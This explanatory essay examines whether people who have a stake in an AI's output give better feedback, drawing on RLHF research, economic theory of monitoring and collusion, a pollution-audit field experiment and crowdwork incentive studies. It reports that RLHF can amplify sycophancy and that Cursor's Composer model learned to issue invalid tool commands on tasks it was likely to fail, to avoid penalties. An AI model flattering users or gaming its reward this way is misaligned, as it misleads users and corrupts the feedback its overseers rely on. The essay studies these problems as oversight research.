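# Do supervisors with a stake in an AI's output give better feedback?

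## What does it mean for an AI's supervisor to have a stake in the output?

Developers train chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems partly on judgments of their output, and businesses use such judgments to decide whether to use a system's work. The person or AI that makes the judgment is the supervisor, or overseer. Some supervisors stand to lose much more than others from a wrong judgment, and it is not obvious whether those with more to lose judge better.

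Suppose two people are comparing the same pair of AI-written programs. One is a contractor paid by the hour to say which is better. The contractor will never run either program and earns the same whichever one they choose. The other is a programmer who is about to put one of the two into a product and will have to repair it if it breaks.

AI companies use both kinds of judgment. OpenAI has used contractors, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that AI models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than people paid for code review. The same models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, relies on working programmers instead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a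 training signal and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

The programmer doesn't necessarily give better feedback than the contractors. Jackson and colleagues call real users "less forgiving", but they are comparing them with simulated tests, not with contractors. The contractors may also have missed bugs because the bugs were hard to see, in which case caring more would not have helped much.

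### How a judgment becomes training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model, whose score is called the reward signal. Many of the judgments come from raters, people hired to judge outputs they will not use themselves.

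The last step makes errors in the ratings matter more than they would in an opinion survey. In the usual formula, the gap between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes idealized training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In this example, training multiplies the odds of flattery over accuracy by 1.5^β. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would flatter 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

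Public reward models do have biases of this sort. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score. They then had an ordinary model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often as the number of answers grew, while on the other prompts it did so less often.

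Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model a careless rater as someone whose choices become more random. This pulls a 60% preference closer to 50%, which weakens the signal but does not reverse it, so a developer can still recover the preference with enough labels. More labels do not help if the raters share a bias. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) point out this problem in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, where the raters are workers who consistently misread what people want from a search engine.

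The two problems overlap. Hurried people tend to take the same shortcuts, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Developers may not notice these shared mistakes. They commonly test a reward model on judgments held back from the training set, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that if those judgments come from the same raters, the test won't detect a bias they share.

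Some stakes make supervisors more careful and others make them favor one sort of answer, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. Training amplifies the favoritism, while some of the extra care only removes noise that more data would have removed anyway. Care is more useful when it exposes flaws that every hurried rater would miss.

Errors can also enter after supervisors have made their judgments. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. Because these commands carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. The programmers' stake in good code didn't prevent this, because the fault was in how the company converted their reactions into a score.

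Scalable oversight aims to find ways of supervising AI on work that the overseer could not judge reliably unaided, for instance by giving the overseer an AI assistant or by having two AIs debate in front of a judge. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that developers can pay people to say which answer is better for now, but that this will eventually stop working. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, promote an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses tasks that experts can do but that neither laypeople nor the model can do reliably alone. In their first trial, people who consulted an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot by about 10 percentage points on hard multiple-choice questions, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The design assumes that everyone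 involved makes a good-faith effort, which is reasonable for studying ability but leaves open what happens when overseers have reasons to be lazy or biased.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is a risk in any system that learns from approval, because people can sincerely prefer answers that agree with them. Casper and colleagues (2023) thought that RLHF could amplify sycophancy, but that it was unclear how much RLHF caused. A user who depends on an answer has a strong reason to want it to be accurate, but may also badly want it to be good news.

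### Four kinds of stake

Overseers have a stake from use when they rely on the output and bear at least part of the harm if it is wrong. The programmer in the opening example has only a partial stake of this kind, because customers also suffer if the code leaks their data.

Having a stake in the output is also different from having a stake in the rating. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user needs a good answer but already has both on the screen, so loses little by picking the worse one. Cai and Li worry that users have no incentive to label carefully, even though they know their own questions best. In a code editor, using a suggestion can also be the way a programmer rates it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, in a system that handles over 400 million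 requests a day. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion ends up with bad code in the file.

Pay gives an overseer a stake when they earn more for judging correctly. For example, a labeling company might include questions with known answers and pay raters a bonus for getting them right. High pay alone doesn't qualify. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* mentions raters whom OpenAI paid $50 an hour, but an hourly rate is the same for right and wrong judgments, so it gives raters a stake only to the extent that they fear losing the job over poor work. Paying per example can be worse because it rewards cutting corners, as Casper and colleagues note.

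Someone with a stake in approval gains if the output passes, whether or not it is right. For example, a manager who has to sign off on AI-written code before a launch has such a stake if their bonus depends on launching by Friday.

The fourth kind is a stake in a particular answer, where the overseer wants one conclusion to be true. For example, an investor who holds a lot of a company's shares has this kind of stake when asking an AI whether the company is sound. Belief or pride can also create it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor answers that match their own beliefs, and conjecture that RLHF yields more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this. If they are right, it would count against the idea that users make the best raters, because the person who needs the answer is usually the person who wrote the prompt.

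One person can easily hold all four stakes. Suppose the programmer will maintain the code, gets a bonus for catching defects in review, has a deadline tomorrow, and personally chose the design the AI was asked to assess. The first two are reasons to look for faults. The deadline is a reason to approve the code without checking it carefully, and pride in the design is a reason to believe an AI that praises it. Knowing only that this programmer has a stake would tell you very little about what feedback to expect.

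### Effort, honesty and ability

A stake can change an overseer's effort, meaning how hard they look, and their honesty, meaning whether they report what they find. Economic models of checking mostly deal with effort. The manager with the Friday launch may understand the bug and sign off anyway, and more time to study the code would not fix that.

Ability is harder to improve with incentives, since a bonus won't quickly teach a rater cryptography. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that automatic scoring systems already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that people with the expertise to judge long texts are hard to hire. Still, people who have a stake because they use the output are often better able to judge it, because people who need something tend to know a lot about it.

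*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) compared how people judge results for their own searches and for other people's. Paid assessors at Google contributed 23,530 searches from their own histories. Each search selected for the experiments went to its owner and five other assessors, who all compared two sets of ten results without any label showing whose search it was. The researchers had made one set worse on average, for example by filling it with results ranked 42nd to 50th where the better set had those ranked 12th to 20th. In all five experiments of this type, owners preferred the better set more strongly than the other assessors did.

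The owners had done these searches in the past and had no particular need for the results now. They still knew what they had been looking for, though, and the researchers presume that this explains the difference. So the study is good evidence about ability, but it provides little evidence about whether a stake from use, meaning a live need for the results, makes people try harder.

A later comparison casts some doubt even on the advantage in knowledge. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote search topics, and both they and outside assessors judged web pages for those topics. The researchers concluded that the outsiders' motivation and training may matter more than who wrote the topic. When they rechecked pages that they had rejected and the outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant.

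### What counts as better feedback

The simplest standard for an overseer's judgment is whether it agrees with the truth. For code, a developer can run tests and compare the results with the overseer's judgment. Many questions have no such test, or none that anyone would want to run. Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent's actions harmed someone. Researchers then use agreement with expert judgment instead, as in sandwiching. This works only while there are experts who know better than the overseer, and it inherits any blind spots those experts have.

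Feedback can also be better or worse for everyone the output affects. A programmer might be right that a piece of code is fast and easy to maintain, but not mind that it records far more about customers than it needs to. An overseer who has a stake because they use the output has a reason to serve their own interests. Whether other people benefit depends on how far their interests coincide with the overseer's.

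The choice of standard can settle the question in advance. Thomas and colleagues treat the label from the person who did the search as correct and count any departure from it as an error. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the company's employees were 24% more accurate by this measure than typical crowd workers, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. It is a sensible standard for search, where the aim is to give searchers what they want. It cannot show that people with a real need judge better than others, since it assumes that they do. (The GPT-4 result does suggest that a labeler can match searchers' preferences fairly well with no stake at all.)

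Whether a supervisor's stake matters also depends on what the feedback is for. *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) found little agreement between people who had created search topics and people who had not, but swapping one group's judgments for the other's only slightly changed the ranking of search systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports the same low agreement and stable rankings on a newer collection. There is less reason to expect such robustness in RLHF, because a ranking averages over many judgments of finished systems, whereas training pushes a model toward whatever the judgments wrongly reward.

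Few studies directly compare how supervisors who will use an AI's output and supervisors who won't judge the same output. The data that companies collect from users rarely allow this comparison, because too much else changes along with the stake. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 choices between AI code completions from 1,642 programmers doing their own work. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.62 with a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers to coding questions, and at no more than 0.1 with standard coding benchmarks. The programmers may have judged differently because they needed the code, but they also brought different tasks, and Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to those tasks. Much of the evidence on stakes is therefore indirect. It comes from settings such as paid labeling or decisions about whether to follow an AI's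 advice, where researchers can vary an incentive and hold the task fixed.

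## Why might a stake improve oversight, and why might it corrupt it?

Long before AI, economists and lawmakers made two recommendations about supervisors' incentives that seem to contradict each other. One is to give supervisors a share of the profits, so that careless supervision costs them money. The other is to keep supervisors from having any financial interest in what they judge.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the classic argument for a stake in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They start with work that people do jointly, such as two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted. A man who slacks off gets all the benefit of taking it easy, while the whole team shares the loss in output, so both men have a reason to slack. The team could appoint someone to watch the lifters and reward or replace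 them depending on how hard they work. But monitoring is also work, so the monitor can slack off too, and so can a second monitor appointed to watch the first.

Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to pay the other team members agreed wages and let the monitor keep whatever the team earns beyond that. A monitor who tolerates slacking then loses the income that harder work would have brought in, so nobody needs to monitor the monitor. They thought this explained why the boss of a traditional firm both supervises the staff and keeps the profits.

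A programmer who has to repair bad code is in a similar position to that boss. A contractor paid by the hour to rate code is more like a monitor on a wage, and somebody has to check the contractor's work.

The supervisor doesn't have to be the one who keeps the profits, though. The blog post *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) repeats a story told by the economist Steven Cheung about teams of men who hauled boats up a fast stretch of the Yangtze while an overseer whipped them. When a horrified American passenger demanded that the whipping stop, the captain replied that the men owned the right to haul boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. The story is only an anecdote, but people with a stake can indeed hire a supervisor who has none, as long as they can tell whether the supervisor is doing the job. The boat-pullers could tell, but a company that hires raters often can't, because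 checking a rating properly may take as long as making it.

Profit-sharing is also hard to copy in AI training. The boss in Alchian and Demsetz's firm keeps all the extra income that good supervision produces. A careful rating slightly improves a model that millions of people may use, so even a rater who uses the model every day gets almost none of the benefit.

### Accepting an answer or working it out

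Stakes also affect whether people use their own judgment at all. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer to a problem and can either accept it or solve the problem alone. A right decision earns the person a reward γ, whether the answer came from them or from the AI, and a wrong one costs them a penalty β. Solving the problem also takes effort, which costs λ. If P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H is the chance that the person would be right alone, the average payoffs are:

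- Accepting: γP_AI − β(1 − P_AI), which equals (γ + β)P_AI − β
- Solving: γP_H − β(1 − P_H) − λ, which equals (γ + β)P_H − β − λ

The −β appears in both and cancels. Dividing what remains by γ + β gives the condition for accepting the AI's answer:

**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

The sum γ + β is how much better off the person is when they are right than when they are wrong, so it measures their stake. Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time on their own, and the effort leaves them worse off by 1. With a stake of 5, they accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 60% of the time, because 0.80 − 1/5 = 0.60. With a stake of 50, the AI has to be right at least 78% of the time. A larger stake brings the threshold closer to 80%, but the threshold stays below 80% unless the effort doesn't leave them worse off at all.

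This means people can over-rely on AI without being gullible or confused. The person in the model knows exactly how accurate they and the AI are. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the stake is 5, solving the problem alone improves their odds by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to them, less than the 1 they lose in effort.

Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives. That seems too strong if the person's reward and penalty cover everything that depends on the decision, since effort worth 1 would then be wasted on a gain of 0.5. The problem is more serious when other people bear most of the consequences. Suppose a right decision is worth 50 more than a wrong one to everyone combined, but the person making it bears only a tenth of the difference. They will act as if the stake were 5 and accept an AI that is right 70% of the time. That saves them effort worth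 1 but leaves the whole group worse off by 5 on average.

An employer could respond by raising the stakes, or by paying for the effort directly. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for people who solve the problem themselves and get it right, which changes the threshold to P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β). A bonus of λ/P_H, or 1.25 in this example, brings the threshold back to exactly 80%. A bonus that is too large causes the opposite mistake. With a stake of 5 and a bonus of 2.5, the threshold rises to 100%, so the person would reject the answer of an AI that is right 99% of the time in order to earn the bonus. (In their experiment, a bonus aimed at the cases where people were likely to do better reduced over-reliance, while a bonus on every case encouraged gaming.)

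The model leaves out some effects a stake might have. It treats P_H as fixed, so a higher stake affects whether people do the work but not how well they do it. It also allows only two choices, but people who use AI often do something in between by reading the answer, testing it, and fixing whatever looks wrong.

### When checking pays

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, covers that middle option. Suppose an error that slips through causes a total loss L, and the person who could check for it bears a share s of that loss. Errors occur at a rate p, a check catches an error with probability d, and each check costs c. If catching an error prevents the whole loss, checking is worth it to that person when

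**s · L · p · d > c**

Suppose a missed error causes a $100 loss, and a check costs the person doing it $2 and has a 50% chance of catching an error. Someone who bears the whole loss saves an average of $50 for each faulty output they check, so they check if more than 4% of outputs contain an error. Someone who bears a tenth of the loss saves only $5, so they don't check unless the error rate is above 40%. Someone who bears less than 4% of the loss never gains from checking, even if every output is wrong.

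A larger stake can greatly affect how much people check, but it can't replace the ability to recognize errors. If a person has no chance of recognizing an error, d is zero and checking is pointless however much they stand to lose. Limited ability also weakens a stake's effect. A novice who catches one error in twenty and bears the whole loss has the same 40% threshold as the more capable checker who bears a tenth of it. A stake may still help indirectly by giving the novice a reason to learn the subject, buy better tools or hire an expert, but only if someone can recognize the error.

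People also have little reason to look for errors that hurt someone else, such as code that leaks customers' data. Making the programmer liable for the leak would help, but the programmer can't pay for millions of dollars in damage, and the share they bear shrinks as the damage grows.

Better AI can also weaken the incentive to check. The person who bears the whole loss checks only when the error rate is above 4%. If the AI makes errors in 4.5% of its outputs, they check everything and catch half the errors, so 2.25% of outputs are used with an error. If the developer reduces the error rate to 3.5%, the person stops checking and all 3.5% get through. They are still better off, because the effort they save outweighs their loss from the extra errors. But more errors now reach everyone else, and if the developer treats accepted outputs as good ones, more errors enter the training data labeled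 as successes.

The condition depends on the error rate multiplied by the loss, so people with a lot at stake may keep checking for rare but large losses. A 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 still justifies a check that costs 2 and catches half the errors. But the person has to know that the chance is 0.1%, which is hard to learn from experience when almost every check finds nothing.

### The case for independence

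The argument so far assumes that the supervisor loses money when bad work gets through. Jean Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a standard reference since its publication in 1986, considers a supervisor who can make money that way. It models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof. If the owner learns that the job is easy, the worker can no longer take it slowly and still collect the pay for a hard job. The worker would therefore like the supervisor to hide the proof and claim to have found nothing.

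Suppose hiding the proof is worth 10 to the worker. If the owner pays the supervisor 6 for revealing it, the worker can offer 7 for silence, and both gain. The owner can prevent the deal by paying at least 10 for the proof, but this makes honest supervision expensive. Tirole's central claim is that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top of an organization.

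A worker can also pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring, so that there is never any evidence to hide (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006, *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*). This kind of collusion is harder to detect because the supervisor can truthfully say they saw nothing wrong.

A company that sells an AI system can hire the firm that evaluates it, and an employer can give a manager a bonus for approving the system on time. If we add such a bonus to Holstein and colleagues' model, so that the person receives an extra amount b for using the AI's answer, the acceptance threshold falls to P_H − (λ + b)/(γ + β). In the example with a stake of 5 and an effort cost of 1, a bonus of 3 lowers the threshold from 60% to zero, so the person would accept even an answer they knew was wrong.

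To limit this problem, US law bans financial auditors from having many kinds of stake in their clients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accountant is not independent of a client if the accounting firm, certain of its staff or their immediate family members have any direct investment in that client, such as stocks, bonds or options. The ban applies even if nobody shows that the investment changed the audit. The *Final Rule* on auditor independence from the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, describes independence as a state of mind, "objectivity and lack of bias", but notes that outsiders usually can't observe this directly. An auditor therefore also doesn't count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be impartial.

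Alchian and Demsetz wanted the monitor to keep the profits, but the law won't let an auditor own a single share in the company being audited. That's because the boss of the loading crew can't get more cargo into the truck by writing a favorable report, while an auditor who owns shares can raise their price by approving misleading accounts and sell before the truth comes out. An auditor who had to keep the shares for decades would have more reason to care about hidden fraud, but would still lose money immediately by reporting it.

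Selling the shares doesn't remove every conflict, because the client usually still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested what happens when a regulator changes that arrangement. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in air emissions and wastewater.

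The system had rules against cheating. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for filing false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors were apparently reporting some readings without taking any samples.

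The experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
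- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks typically took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there didn't know about these visits, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants were emitting under both systems.

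Auditors in the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

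The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system. So better auditors joining the scheme doesn't fully explain the improvement.

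Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

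The experiment shows that the reform worked as a whole, but not how much each part contributed. The researchers measured the 80% reduction late in the second year, when all four parts were in force. By then, auditors no longer depended on the plants for work and also earned more for being accurate, so the result doesn't prove that independence alone made them more honest.

| Part of the reform | What it changed for the auditor | Evidence on its separate effect |
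|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lenient auditors no longer attracted more clients | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Pay no longer came from the plant, and it covered the cost of real tests | None |
| Back-checks | False readings were more likely to come to light | Tentative |
| Accuracy pay | The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate | Suggestive, but not from random assignment |

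During the first year, before accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system gradually fell. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for existing trends. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, assuming nothing else changed at the same time for only one group of plants. Duflo and colleagues could not confirm the inference with back-checks, because they had none from the old system for the first year.

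The bonus probably wasn't the only cause, because auditors in the reformed system reported higher pollution from the beginning. That could reflect their independence from the plants, the back-checks, or both. Auditors knew in the first year that someone would check their accuracy, and they may have expected to lose the work if they did badly. Later, audit firms that had recently faced a back-check at one plant also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they began to suspect they would face checks there too.

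Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a higher fee. Back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. They point to a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

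The back-checks also avoid a weakness in the checking condition above. The colleges repeated a fixed share of readings whether or not they expected to find errors, so the checking wouldn't stop when errors became rare. An AI company could do the same by having a second team recheck a random sample of its raters' judgments.

But the pollution auditors' work was unusually easy to check. They knew how to measure pollutants, and another team with the same equipment could repeat the measurement a few days later. The reform gave them better reasons to do work they could already do and to report the results honestly. With a long AI-written proof or security review, a second team may miss the same subtle mistake as the first, and paying supervisors for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with each other.

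### Answering to other people

A supervisor can have a reputation at stake as well as money. People who expect to explain a judgment to someone else, a condition psychologists call accountability, have a reason to avoid looking careless or foolish. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse.

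Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question their own views if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. This works best when they don't know the audience's views, and when the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgment, knows the subject reasonably well, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

These conditions make sense given that people want to look good to their audience. If they know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest way to look good is to say it. If they have already committed to a position, defending it is easier than reconsidering. When neither shortcut is available, they have to anticipate objections, which means examining the evidence from more than one side.

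If a rater has to explain their choices to the head of a team that built a new model, and knows the team hopes the model will win, that accountability may push them toward choosing it. The rater would do better explaining the choices to someone who doesn't reveal which model they favor, or doesn't know which model gave which answer. Similarly, in experiments on performance reviews, raters who had to answer to the person they were rating inflated their scores, while those who had to answer to the experimenter rated more accurately.

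Even a neutral audience doesn't guarantee better judgment. People who want to appear thorough may give weight to irrelevant details, which makes some biases worse. A later review, Hall (2015), lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, writing about intelligence agencies for the National Academies, warned that accountability is "no panacea" and called for field trials before agencies adopted new forms of it. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only specialized, carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical. Politicians, for example, are highly accountable under the wrong conditions, since they routinely pay pollsters to find out what their audience thinks.

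Later research complicates the advice to judge people on how they reason instead of on whether they turn out to be right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports on a forecasting tournament in which some participants were held accountable for their reasoning, some for their accuracy and some for both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. Accountability for reasoning, however, led participants to share more useful knowledge with others. Accountability for both improved accuracy compared with accountability for reasoning alone, and improved knowledge sharing compared with accountability for accuracy alone.

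Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. Supervisors of AI sometimes do, for example when code crashes, but a rater who compares two legal explanations may never learn what happened to the person who followed one. Where outcomes are slow or hidden, asking supervisors to explain their reasoning may be the only practical way to hold them accountable.

### Rewards for accuracy and rewards for approval

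The arguments for stakes and for independence mostly concern different kinds of stake, so they conflict much less than they appear to. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor loses money by letting bad work through, which is close to a stake from use. The reward and penalty in Holstein and colleagues' model can represent a stake from either use or pay. Tirole and the auditing rules mainly address stakes in approval, where the supervisor can gain by letting bad work through. Tirole's remedy is to pay the supervisor for producing evidence, so even in the economic theory of collusion, the supervisor should have something to gain. The Gujarat reform combined both approaches by removing the auditors' reason to please the plants and then paying the auditors for accuracy.

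Neither line of economic argument explains much about the effect of a stake in a particular answer, because in these models supervisors know what they have found and decide whether to report it. Someone who badly wants an answer to be true may sincerely misread the evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, which suggests that they had been cutting corners or lying. That result doesn't show whether money would correct a bias that people can't see in themselves.

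AI companies face a harder case when one person has both a stake from use and a stake in approval. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 12 for launching an AI system on time and would bear a tenth of the loss if it failed. Even if the system is certain to fail and the failure costs 100, the manager loses 10 and still comes out 2 ahead. The company could make the manager bear more of the loss, or keep the bonus and give the decision to someone who doesn't receive it.

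## Does paying data labelers for quality improve their labels?

The pollution auditors in Gujarat already knew how to take accurate readings, so better incentives could improve their reports quickly. Data labelers do a wider range of work. Experiments suggest that an accuracy bonus improves labels when it is large enough to notice and when taking more care leads to better answers, and that otherwise it does little or nothing.

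Most of these experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where people do short tasks, such as labeling images, for small payments. The main ones date from 2009 to 2015, before workers could easily hand such tasks to a chatbot. None of them asked people to judge an AI's output.

### More money and better work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether higher pay improves people's work. They paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order, as The Pennsylvania Gazette describes. They assigned each person one of three pay rates. Higher-paid people did more work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

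The Gazette calls the money a bonus for accuracy, but Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task. If they are right, careless work earned as much as careful work, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of paying for quality. Mason and Watts did find that the form of payment affected effort, with workers trying harder when they earned nothing until they had finished a whole bundle of tasks.

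Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). Only two clearly improved accuracy, and in both a worker's pay depended on other workers' answers. One asked workers to think about how their peers would respond. The other took money away when a worker's answers disagreed with everyone else's. A reward for correct answers had no clear effect, but it was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base payment.

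*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) investigates why such results disagree. In its first experiment, 1,000 workers earned $0.50 for finding spelling mistakes in an article. The researchers had planted 20 mistakes so they could measure accuracy exactly. Some workers were also offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. On average, they found 1.3 more mistakes than workers who weren't offered a bonus.

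Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally improved by the same amount. Flat pay can still give workers a stake in doing well if they think someone might reject their work, and raising it gives them more to lose. People who post tasks on MTurk can reject bad work, and the worker then earns nothing and gets a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of other tasks. Among workers without a bonus, those whom Ho and colleagues promised to pay for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who had no such promise. But paying everyone extra cost $1.50 per worker, compared with $0.97 when only accurate workers got the bonus.

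The size of the bonus mattered too. In a follow-up, a 5-cent bonus made little difference, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. This could explain why Shaw and colleagues saw so little effect from 3 cents. A very small bonus can even make performance worse. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but students offered a tiny one did worse than students offered nothing.

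Workers improved by similar amounts whether the bonus required finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found, although the result for 25% could more easily be due to chance. Requiring 100% produced no clear improvement, possibly because some workers decided they had no hope of earning the bonus.

### Where effort makes a difference

Ho and colleagues then tried a $1 accuracy bonus on other tasks. They also measured whether workers who took longer did better when there was no bonus.

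| Task | What an extra minute went with | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 0.42 more mistakes found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Saying whether the pictures in 20 pairs were identical | 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No clear difference | No clear difference |

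The handwriting was so easy that workers got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, which left little room to improve. That can't explain the result for speech, where they got only 75.4% right. The researchers tried three accuracy targets, and none helped. People who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may not do any better by playing the clip again.

Ho and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy works on tasks where more effort produces better results. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the bonuses worked, because workers chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more conscientious. Four tasks are also too few to establish a general rule. But an older review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth of 74 papers on incentives in laboratory experiments similarly found that pay for performance helped with memory, clerical work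 and some kinds of problem-solving, where trying harder tends to improve results.

The same bonus could improve a rater's judgments of AI output on some questions but not others. It could get them to check two summaries against the original document, but it won't help them much in comparing two proofs from a branch of mathematics they never studied. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a fixed wage to see whether people who spend longer do better. A company can only do that if it can measure quality.

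### Workers who care about the project

People can have reasons besides money to work carefully. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that the labels would help researchers identify tumor cells, and thanked the workers for their help. They told a second group only that they were marking "objects of interest". They told a third group the same thing, but warned them that nobody would keep their labels.

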